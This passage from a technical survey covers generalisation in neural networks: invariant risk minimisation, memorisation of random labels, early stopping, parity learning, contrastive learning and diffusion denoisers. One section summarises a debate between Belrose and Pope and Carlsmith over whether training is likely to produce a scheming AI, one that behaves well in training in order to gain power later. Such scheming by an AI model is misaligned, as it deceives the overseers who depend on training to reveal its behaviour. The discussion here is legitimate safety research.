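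The constraint requires the same predictor, applied to the features, to be optimal in every environment. If $\mathcal{H}_w$ is unrestricted and the loss is squared, the optimal predictor in environment $e$ is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}_e[y \mid \Phi(x)]$, so the constraint requires these means to agree across environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives this same criterion for invariance.

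The standard test is Colored MNIST. Each image is labelled 0 if its digit is below 5 and 1 otherwise, and a random 25% of the labels are then flipped. The digit's colour matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment. Suppose both labels are equally common. If $\Phi$ outputs only the colour, the average label of red digits is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, so the constraint fails. If it outputs only whether the digit is at least 5, the average label for digits of 5 or more is 0.75 in both, and the constraint holds. The best invariant predictor is then right 75% of the time in every environment, although colour alone would do better in training.

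Whether colour satisfies the constraint depends on the loss. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that the best classifier on a representation depends only on where the probability of label 1 crosses one half. With zero-one loss, the best classifier based on colour assigns 1 to red digits in both training environments, so colour would satisfy the constraint. The paper adds that invariant representations are hard to find in practice and that the search is sometimes theoretically intractable.

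### Invariant prediction as a game

The original problem is difficult because every change to $\Phi$ changes the best predictor in each environment. Ahuja and colleagues reformulate it as a game. Each environment has its own classifier, chosen to lower the loss in that environment, and the overall prediction uses the average of all the classifiers. At an equilibrium, changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the loss in its environment.

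They prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of functions in $\mathcal{H}_w$ are also in $\mathcal{H}_w$. With two environments, the average is $(w_1 + w_2)/2$. If another predictor $w'$ had a lower loss in the first environment, replacing $w_1$ with $2w' - w_2$ would make the average equal to $w'$. At equilibrium no such improvement exists, so the average must be optimal in both environments.

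The proof needs $2w' - w_2$ to be an allowed function. This requirement holds for linear functions and for $L^p$, the class of functions whose absolute value, raised to the power $p$, has a finite integral. On a bounded region, $L^p$ includes every bounded measurable function. The requirement fails for ReLU networks of a fixed size, because the sum of two such networks can have twice as many corners as either.

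Ahuja and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks of arbitrary depth by universal approximation. If a ReLU network $\hat f$ has an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from a function $f$ in $L^1$, and the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the output, then

$$|R_e(f) - R_e(\hat f)| \le L\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[|f(x)-\hat f(x)|\big] \le L\varepsilon.$$

If $f$ has a strictly lower loss than the current average, a close enough network does too, so the proof still works. This use of approximation is sound because the argument compares only losses, and small average errors barely change them. If width is unlimited as well, the approximation is unnecessary, since two ReLU networks placed side by side compute their sum exactly. In either case, the theorem concerns networks of unlimited size.

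A second theorem shows that if the predictors are unrestricted ($\mathcal{H}_w$ is $L^p$) and $\Phi$ is invertible and sufficiently smooth, one can leave out $\Phi$ and work with the raw inputs, because every function of $\Phi(x)$ is also a function of $x$. The theorem assumes that some invertible representation allows an invariant predictor, but none does on Colored MNIST under a squared or cross-entropy loss. An invertible representation keeps both shape and colour, and the probability of label 1 for a red digit of 5 or more is 12/13 in the first environment and 27/28 in the second. $\Phi$ has to discard the colour to satisfy the constraint, and an invertible function cannot do that.

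The experiments are consistent with this. Ordinary training reached 84.9% accuracy on the Colored MNIST training data and 10.5% on the test data. The game without a learned representation reached 59.9% on the test data, with a standard deviation of 2.7 over ten runs, and the original method reached 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6. But the game did not settle at an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues describe oscillations in which one environment's classifier increases the model's reliance on colour while the other's decreases it. They stop training once the oscillations are stable and the training accuracy has dropped below a threshold, so they stop at a point when the model relies little on colour. The stopping rule therefore accounts for much of the test accuracy, which the theorem about equilibria cannot explain.

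### A representation that passes the test and fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) examined whether the objective selects the right predictor in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, and an input is an invertible function of two groups of hidden features. The invariant features $z_c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have mean $y\mu_e$, which varies between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each training environment, so a small sample cannot cause any failure.

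When inputs and representations are linear, the result depends on the number of environments. If there are more than $d_e$ environments, then under mild conditions every non-trivial solution that satisfies the constraint uses only invariant features. Otherwise, some solution that satisfies the constraint uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the correct predictor.

Without linearity, even this guarantee no longer holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the objective people use in practice, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient of each $R_e$ with respect to $w$. Their counterexample has three steps, given here for environmental features of variance 1.

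1. Draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of environmental features in training. In many dimensions, nearly all points of a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean, so a ball of slightly larger radius contains almost the whole cluster.
2. Inside the balls, let $\Phi$ return only the invariant features. The predictor is then exactly the correct one.
3. Outside the balls, let $\Phi$ return all the features. The predictor then equals the one from ordinary training, which relies on the environmental features too.

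The share of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With $d_e = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four examples in a million. The penalty is proportional to $p^2$, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. It may even score better than the correct predictor, because it has a lower loss on the few examples outside the balls.

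If the clusters in a new environment lie far enough from those in training, almost all inputs fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like an ordinary one. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also reversed, and is strong enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of inputs. The objective could exclude such solutions if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training would then work as well.

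The counterexample depends on an unrestricted function, since $\Phi$ jumps at the surface of each ball. The proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent on a real network would find such a function, so it doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way. But if $\Phi$ can be arbitrary, the invariant risk minimisation objective barely constrains what happens outside the training environments. An argument for the method therefore needs either restrictions on $\Phi$, such as the linearity in the first result, or evidence about which representations training tends to produce.

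### Why free values help one theory more than the other

The unconstrained features model assumes that a network can produce any features on the training examples, and it needs this freedom only there. Random-label experiments test this assumption, and neural collapse is a claim about those examples too. When the model is wrong, as with AdamW or several final layers, the errors come from the penalties and the optimiser, and researchers can detect them by measuring features on the training set.

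Invariant risk minimisation has to make predictions in environments that nobody has sampled. The ability to fit arbitrary labels does not help with this, and on a finite training set it makes the constraint useless. If a network memorises the training labels in all environments, its squared training loss is zero in each of them, and no other predictor can have a lower one. The constraint then holds and the gradient penalty is zero, even if the network relied on colour to fit most of the images.

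The networks in the Colored MNIST experiments were not in this situation. Ordinary training reached a training accuracy of 84.9%, almost exactly what colour alone would give, since colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other. A network that had memorised the labels, including the quarter that were flipped away from the digit's true group, would have reached 100%.

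## What trained networks predict on new inputs

A simple way to test whether training constrains a network's predictions on new images is to train two networks on the same examples from different starting weights and compare their predictions. If training imposed no constraint, there would be no reason to expect the networks to agree. The result depends on whether the training labels follow a pattern.

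### Twenty networks with the same labels

For *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth trained 60 convolutional networks on three versions of CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set. Twenty networks had the true labels, twenty had random labels, and twenty had the original labels but random pixels in place of the photographs. The networks within each group differed only in their random starting weights.

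After every epoch, Attri and Guth recorded the probabilities that each network assigned to the ten classes. The entropy of such an output, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures its uncertainty and is zero when one class has all the probability. If $p_m$ is the output of network $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all twenty, their disagreement is

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{m=1}^{20} H(p_m),$$

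on a scale where an even spread over ten classes has entropy 10. If all twenty networks are certain of the same class, $D$ is 0. If ten are certain that an image shows a cat and ten that it shows a truck, $D$ is about 3. If each is certain of a class drawn independently at random, $D$ averages about 8.9.

With true labels, disagreement between networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while on the training images and then agreed almost perfectly, but on test images their disagreement kept rising as their outputs grew more confident. In further runs with different starting weights, the predicted labels for a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes. With random pixels, disagreement on new inputs rose even further, close to the level expected from equally confident networks whose predicted classes are independent. Disagreement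 with random labels was somewhat below that level.

So fitting the same 50,000 random labels does not determine what a network predicts on new images. This rules out some simple accounts of memorisation. If each network gave a new image the label of the nearest training image, under some fixed measure of distance, all twenty would have agreed. They would also have agreed if they followed the kernel formula for very wide networks that start with zero output, because that formula doesn't contain the starting weights.

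Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise arbitrary labels, but the experiment doesn't quite show this, because each network could still compute a fairly smooth function and the networks could differ only in which one. Agreement doesn't prove learning either, since twenty networks with a narrow spike at each training image and the same constant everywhere else would agree on nearly all new images. Disagreement does imply errors, because at most one of the answers can be right. The paper cites a 2022 result by Jiang and colleagues that the disagreement between separately trained networks closely tracks their error on new data.

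Two earlier studies found the same contrast. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared networks through their gradients and concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), Morcos and colleagues compared what networks compute internally and found that, in the deep layers, networks that generalised were much more similar to each other than networks that had memorised were.

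### Larger sets can take fewer repetitions

Attri and Guth also ran 240 networks of eight widths on five training sets of between 3,125 and 50,000 images, and stopped each run at 100% training accuracy or after 100 epochs. In half of the runs, the batch size and step size were fixed. In the other half, both grew in proportion to the training set, so that the number of updates per epoch stayed the same. The width needed to memorise $n$ images grew roughly as a power of $n$, with these exponents:

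| Training data | Fixed batch and step size | Both scaled with $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Random labels | about 0.4 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5–0.7 | 0.54–0.93 |

With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the number of images requires a network about 32% wider. The number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so fitting $n$ images takes a number of weights roughly proportional to $n^{0.8}$, which is fairly close to the proportional growth that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured. The results for random pixels are harder to reconcile with theirs, since they found noise images easier to fit than photographs. One possible reason is the limit of 100 epochs, because a network that is large enough but learns slowly would be recorded as too small.

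The number of epochs is also the number of times a network has seen each example. For networks with four times the base width and a fixed batch size, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

with $b$ between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The last two columns of the table apply the formula with $b = 75{,}000$.

| Training data | Limit $a$ for large $n$ | 3,125 images | 50,000 images |
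|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

When there are more images, the network needs to be shown each one fewer times. This is expected with true labels, because each extra image helps to teach the rule, but it is surprising with random labels, because one image's label gives no information about another's.

Attri and Guth conclude that the networks do not store the examples independently, but do not identify the mechanism. The formula may simply reflect a start-up phase of fixed length, after which each image needs about $a$ more presentations. With 108 images per batch, $b/n$ epochs come to $b/108$ updates, or about 700, whatever the size of the training set. The runs with scaled batches don't rule this out, because their step size grew with the training set, so each epoch could still move the weights further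 when there were more images. In those runs, the advantage of larger sets disappeared for random pixels, and networks given 12,500 or more such images did not memorise them all within 100 epochs. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once, and they present the formula as a summary of their measurements, not as a general law.

An older experiment gave a conflicting result. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced some of the training images with Gaussian noise and counted the epochs needed to fit every label. The number rose with the size of the training set, and rose much more steeply when the set contained noise. The two experiments used different networks and optimiser settings, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

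### Patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether networks fit real data the way they fit noise. They trained 100 perceptrons for one epoch each, from different starting weights, and counted how often each of 1,000 examples was misclassified. With real data, some examples were almost always classified correctly and others almost never. With random inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. Real examples therefore differ in difficulty, as one would expect if networks fit them through shared patterns. If a network stored each example separately, all should be about equally hard.

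With random labels on real images, the variation was larger than chance, so the networks were using some shared structure even there.

They also measured how complicated the learned function was. A test image counts as critical if changing its pixel values by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, can change the predicted class. The share of critical images shows how dense the boundaries between classes are near the data. This share rose during training and then levelled off, at a much higher value for networks trained on random labels or noise images than for those trained on real data.

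When between 20% and 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set. As the network went on to fit the wrong labels, this accuracy fell and the share of critical images rose sharply. The network thus learned the general pattern first and later changed its function to fit the exceptions. Regularisers, especially dropout, could greatly slow the fitting of random labels on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy on real data. This qualifies the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues that explicit regularisation matters little.

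If networks learn patterns first, stopping training early should protect them from wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST with some labels replaced at random. After 200 epochs, it had fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and did badly on test images. When they stopped after a few epochs, it predicted the original labels for close to 100% of the training images, including most of the mislabelled ones, even with half of the labels corrupted.

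The neural tangent kernel shows why. For example, a very wide two-layer ReLU network of the kind Du and colleagues analysed might be trained on ten inputs, each 5 degrees from every other, with eight labelled 1 and two mislabelled as $-1$. Its kernel has one large eigenvalue, 4.86, whose eigenvector weights all ten inputs equally, and nine eigenvalues of 0.016. The network therefore fits the average label, 0.6, about 300 times faster than it fits the differences between labels.

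| Time | Output on correctly labelled inputs | Output on mislabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Limit | 1 | $-1$ |

At time 1, the output has the correct sign for all ten inputs. For the two mislabelled inputs, its sign matches the corrupted labels only after about time 30. The early output is also close to the average label in the neighbourhood, which would be the conditional mean if the true probability of label 1 there were 80%. So in this example, a network stopped early comes closer to the best unrestricted function than one trained to zero loss.

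Li and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs that fall into $K$ tight clusters, each with one correct label. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation, and its required width depends on the clusters but not on the number of examples. After at most on the order of $K$ training steps, it gives the correct label to every input in every cluster, including the mislabelled ones. To fit a wrong label later, it must give different outputs for two inputs within a small distance $\varepsilon_0$ of each other. If their labels differ by $\delta$, the weights must move at least about $\delta/\varepsilon_0$ from their initial values.

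The theorem tolerates much less label noise than the experiment. At most $\delta/8$ of the labels in each cluster can be wrong, where $\delta$ is the smallest gap between the numbers that stand for different classes. These numbers lie between $-1$ and 1, so for ten classes $\delta$ is at most 2/9 and the permitted share is below 3%. Real images also don't form such tight clusters. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels corrupted, a residual network whose training was stopped early had clearly higher losses on most wrongly labelled images than on correctly labelled ones. When 50% were corrupted, the losses of the two groups overlapped.

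### What networks keep from random labels

Even when all labels are random, the inputs shape a network's weights. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that after training on random labels, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights has the same principal directions as the covariance matrix of the inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and that the starting weights favour no direction.

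The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and vary a lot along the first and little along the second. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate leaves the distributions of inputs and starting weights unchanged, and the random labels are independent of both coordinates. The trained weights must therefore have the same distribution after the flip. But the flip reverses the sign of the covariance between a neuron's two weights, so that covariance must be zero, as it is between the two input coordinates. The argument fails with true labels, because they could depend on the second coordinate.

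This alignment makes later training faster. Maennel and colleagues trained a 14-layer convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training on 25,000 other images. It fitted the new images faster than a network with fresh random weights, whether the new images had real or random labels. They rescaled the weights after the first stage to rule out weight size as the cause. In a small network, they got almost all of the benefit without training on random labels. They instead drew the first-layer filters at random from a distribution with the covariance that such training produces.

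They then computed suitable starting weights for three convolutional layers directly from the images. After 1,000 steps of training on real labels, the network with these weights reached 56% test accuracy and 68% training accuracy, compared with 53% and 58% from standard starting weights.

Training first on random labels did not always help. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, it slowed later training because many neurons in the last layers stopped responding to new images. This effect was weaker in wider networks. In the main example, final test accuracy on real labels was also lower with this first stage than without it, even where later training was faster.

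Becker and colleagues looked for memorisation in networks trained on true labels. They gave every ImageNet training image a second label, drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities, and trained a vision transformer on the true classes. They also trained an extra linear layer to predict the random label from the transformer's final features. The layer's errors did not affect the transformer, so the transformer was not trained to store the random labels. By the end of training, the layer predicted about 70% of them correctly. The same layer failed on the features of an untrained transformer, so training had made the images easier to tell apart individually.

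The random labels became more predictable with depth. After the first of the twelve blocks, the extra linear layer got almost none of them right. The features most useful for classification also seem to identify single images, which the authors take as a sign that the network memorises much of its training set. The result shows that a linear layer can separate the images in almost arbitrary ways, but not that the class predictions depend on this. Either way, a network can have features flexible enough to fit random labels and still classify most new images correctly.

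Becker and colleagues then penalised the transformer whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. Test accuracy didn't improve on small subsets of ImageNet, and it fell on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorising single examples helps when a class has few of them, because a new image may resemble one of those examples more than it resembles what they happen to have in common. When they penalised only the last block, random labels became more predictable from earlier blocks, so some of the memorisation had moved there.

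### Parity functions

There are also targets that a network can represent but that ordinary training doesn't find. The standard example is parity. Take an input $x$ of $d$ bits and a fixed subset $S$ of the positions. The label is

$$\chi_S(x) = (-1)^{\text{number of ones among the bits in } S}.$$

With four bits and $S = \{1, 3\}$, the input 1101 has a single 1 in those positions, so its label is $-1$, and 1111 has two, so its label is 1. Flipping any bit in $S$ flips the label, so you learn nothing about the label until you know every bit in $S$.

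*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes training a network to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset $S$ of $d$ input bits. The network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU neurons, and the paper proves that $3d/2$ are enough to compute any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

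The reason is that the gradient is almost the same for every choice of $S$. For squared loss with a factor of one half, its component for weight $w_j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \chi_S(x))\, g_j(x)\big], \qquad g_j(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}.$$

Only the part $\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\, g_j(x)]$ depends on the target. If $S$ and $T$ are different subsets, the product $\chi_S \chi_T$ is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of them. This is 1 and $-1$ equally often, so any two parities are uncorrelated. They behave like perpendicular directions of length 1, and the squared components of $g_j$ along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its own squared length:

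$$\sum_{S} \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\, g_j(x)]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2].$$

There are $2^d$ parities, so the squared size of the part that depends on the target, summed over all weights and averaged over $S$, is at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G^2$ is the average squared length of the gradient of $f$.

For 30-bit inputs, the typical signal is at most about $G/33{,}000$. Averaging over $B$ examples leaves sampling noise of order $G/\sqrt{B}$, so detecting the signal would require about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. The bound holds for every architecture, so a bigger network helps only if its gradients are enormously larger.

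Networks can have similar trouble with images. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to tell whether, across several small pictures of lines, the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. Networks that also received the correct answer for each picture learned the task within 2,500 steps. When each example contained enough pictures, networks that received only the final odd-or-even answer made no progress, even after 20,000 steps.

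For a parity, the best unrestricted function is the parity itself, which has zero population loss and is in the network's function class. If training reached this optimum, the network would have perfect accuracy on new inputs. Even if it didn't, a wide enough network would still fit the parity labels on a finite training set, as it fits random ones.

Networks can avoid this failure when only a few bits matter, because there are far fewer candidate targets and the gradient can carry more signal. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible subsets, compared with about $10^{15}$ if any subset is allowed. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every kind of network, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth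 of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of input bits, $d$, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits.

In most of these runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this advantage before it affects the error. A random search could also produce a sudden drop, but it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

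*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently with small batches and carefully constructed starting weights that don't depend on the target. With small batches, the gradient carries information about individual examples that averaging over many examples would remove. Without label noise, a parity is easy to work out from individual examples by solving linear equations. The negative results therefore apply to training as people normally do it, rather than to every possible network.

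### Counting functions or counting weights

Most of the functions that fit a training set are useless on new data, which invites the conclusion that training will probably find a useless one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) show how badly this reasoning fails. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

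$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}.$$

Among the functions that fit the training sums, the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute, yet networks trained on this task do generalise. This is because the count, like the no-free-lunch theorem, gives every function equal weight, while training favours some functions over others. Networks can still represent functions that fit the training data and generalise badly. The essay describes an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for errors on held-out data. They found weights with near-perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy, often close to the weights that normal training finds.

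Belrose and Pope use the example against an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. Carlsmith had discussed the argument that many goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well without an ulterior motive, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that this argument and the one in the example both treat every possibility as equally likely without justification. They make the same objection to the looser version that Carlsmith prefers, in which scheming deserves some weight simply because there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer.

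Critics answered that the addition example counts the wrong things, because training searches over weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. If a rule takes up 100 of them and the rest have no effect, $2^{900}$ settings compute that rule. If a particular lookup table of the training examples takes up 600 bits, only $2^{400}$ settings contain it, even if each of those settings computes a different function on new inputs. The rule therefore has $2^{500}$ times as many settings as the table. The same idea underlies Madhow and Wang's result for randomly drawn weights. On this view, one should compare how many weight settings lead to each outcome, or how simple each outcome is for a network to implement, and the failure of one crude count doesn't discredit the method.

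That reply shows that a counting argument could work in principle, but it doesn't establish that scheming is likely. For that, one would have to know how much of a network's capacity a scheming system needs compared with an honest one, and the critics concede that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do the count properly. Carlsmith considers the argument that schemers are simpler because almost any simple goal could motivate scheming, but complains that discussions of simplicity are often too vague. Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming, since networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. Neither side has measured this for scheming, whereas for addition one can test the network on new sums.

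## Contrastive learning and diffusion models: where the unrestricted optimum misleads

For parity, the best unrestricted function is the one people want, but training often fails to find it. In contrastive learning and diffusion models, a network can be more useful when it misses the optimum. A contrastive objective can have many optimal functions, some of them useless. A diffusion model's objective has exactly one optimal function for each training set, and that function can only reproduce examples from that set. In both cases, the useful behaviour has to come from the architecture and the training procedure.

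### Learning from altered copies

Contrastive learning uses unlabelled data to train a network to turn each input into a vector, called its representation. The engineer makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. Training pulls the vectors for two copies of the same image together and pushes the vectors for different images apart. The engineer then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its vectors for labelled images. This classifier's accuracy is called the downstream accuracy.

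A popular version of the loss is

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)} + \sum_{i} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)}}\right],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are copies of the same input and the $x_i^-$ are copies of inputs drawn at random.

Several theorists had proved that a low contrastive loss guarantees a low downstream error. Their bounds depend on the loss, the alterations and the dimension of the vectors, but not on which functions the network can compute or how it is trained, so they hold for every function. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022), Saunshi, Ash and colleagues argue that such bounds can't explain why contrastive learning works. Both losses in their argument are population losses, so the problem isn't a lack of data.

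The older guarantees assume that altered copies of different images in a class overlap, as a close crop of one dog might look just like a crop of another. Pulling copies of the same image together then links the dogs to each other. Saunshi and colleagues consider the case without overlap, where each altered copy can come from only one original, so nothing in the loss connects two dogs. They prove that for any representation there is another whose contrastive loss is at least as low but whose downstream accuracy is close to guessing. The proof uses $N$ equally likely inputs, half in each of two classes, and has three steps.

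1. Give all copies of an input the same vector, namely the average of their old ones. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise it.
2. Shuffle these vectors among the inputs. The loss compares all pairs of inputs with equal weight, so it doesn't change.
3. Count the possible labellings. With $N$ fixed vectors in $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers can produce only about $N^d$ labellings, but there are nearly $2^N$ ways to divide the inputs into two equal classes. So for some shuffle, every linear classifier gets almost half of the inputs wrong.

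An example with four images shows the effect. The vectors for two cats are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and those for two dogs are at $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, so a line through the origin can separate cats from dogs. Swapping the second cat with the first dog puts the cats at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the dogs at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The set of vectors and the loss stay the same, but any line through the origin that avoids the four points now has one cat and one dog on each side, so its accuracy is 50%.

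For a million inputs and 128-dimensional vectors, the proof gives a representation with the lowest possible loss and a downstream error of at least 47%. Any guarantee based on the loss alone must hold for that representation too, so it can't ensure an error below 47% and is almost useless. A similar argument works when the vectors must have a fixed length, provided that the same random choices generate the copies of every input.

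### The same loss with 100% or 50% accuracy

Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with inputs of 50 coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, labelled by the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. An alteration leaves those ten alone and multiplies the other 40 by a random number between 0 and 1, so it changes only what is irrelevant to the label, as an ideal alteration would. But shrinking a coordinate does not change its sign, so one can recover the original input from any altered copy, and the copies of different inputs never overlap.

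A linear model and a small multilayer perceptron were trained on 50,000 inputs and tested on 12,500 others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal function | 4.939 | 100 |
| Another optimal function | 4.939 | 50 |
| Perceptron | 5.039 ± 0.001 | 74.1 ± 4.3 |
| Perceptron with weight decay | 5.040 ± 0.002 | 89.5 ± 4.9 |
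| Linear model | 5.134 ± 0.002 | 99.5 ± 0.1 |

The linear model has the worst loss in the table but does better downstream than either perceptron. Weight decay barely changes the perceptron's loss but raises its accuracy by about 15 points.

The linear model does well because it cannot compute signs. Two altered copies of an input agree perfectly in the first ten coordinates. In each of the other 40, one copy has the value $\tau x$ and the other $\tau' x$, with $\tau$ and $\tau'$ drawn independently, so their correlation is

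$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2]} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = \frac34.$$

A linear representation that uses these coordinates gives different vectors to copies of the same input, which raises its loss, so it can achieve a lower loss by relying on the first ten. An unrestricted function can first take the sign of every coordinate, which makes all 50 equally reliable, and using the relevant ones then gives no lower loss than using the others. For a related loss and a label that equals one of the ten coordinates, Saunshi and colleagues prove that a linear model's downstream error is at most 320 times the gap between its loss and the lowest loss of any linear model, but no such bound is possible for unrestricted functions.

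### Contrastive learning on images and text

Altered copies of different real images hardly overlap. This would matter less if they overlapped a lot. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same class a new altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. With so little overlap, a guarantee that HaoChen and colleagues proved in 2021 is informative only if the contrastive loss is extremely close to its minimum.

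A residual network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (an architecture made of perceptrons) had similar downstream accuracy at a given loss when trained with the standard alterations. They differed more when the researchers left out random cropping and flipping. In the most extreme test, the researchers replaced 16 pixels of every altered copy with a code that identified the original image, so that different images had no altered copies in common. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the residual network, but their downstream accuracy was close to guessing. The residual network was unaffected, although its loss was far from the minimum.

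They also looked for a bad representation under the standard alterations. During training, they subtracted each class's average vector before computing the loss, so the network could lower its loss without separating the classes. This produced a low contrastive loss but poor downstream accuracy. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a good representation. The result doesn't suggest that ordinary training would fail this way, because the subtraction uses the class labels.

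Experiments on text gave similar results. On news articles from four topics, a model that averages one vector per word reached about 90% accuracy. When the alteration deleted 30% of the words, a transformer reached a very low contrastive loss but failed at the classification. When it kept only the first or second half of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed. Both did well when the full article was added as a third option. Under the older theory, this should not help, because including full articles makes overlap between different articles less likely.

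In *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that the best representation among nearly unrestricted functions ignores everything that the alterations change. If its vectors can be long enough, it also depends on every feature that the alterations leave unchanged. In the example with 50 coordinates, the alterations leave all 50 signs unchanged, so such a representation depends on all of them. The theorem shows which information the vectors contain, but not whether a linear classifier can use it. Shi and colleagues conclude that a useful guarantee needs assumptions about inductive bias, and go on to assume linear data and linear representations.

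### The best denoiser for a finite training set

A diffusion model is a network trained to recover a training image $x$ from a noisy copy $y$ with the smallest squared error. The copy is $x$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and training covers many values of $\sigma$. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise and gradually lowers $\sigma$, using the network's output to update the image at each step.

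Because the loss is squared, the best unrestricted denoiser is the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$. If the average covered all possible photographs, this denoiser would generate images with exactly the right probabilities. But training uses only $n$ images, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y$ came from $x_i$ is

$$w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^n \exp\!\big(-\lVert y - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)},$$

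so the best denoiser for the training set is a weighted average of the training images:

$$D^*(y, \sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\, x_i.$$

A denoiser's training loss, unlike a classifier's, constrains the output at every possible input $y$, because Gaussian noise can move a training image to any point in space.

A standard way to generate images without adding fresh noise at each step is to follow the equation

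$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma} = \frac{y - D^*(y,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

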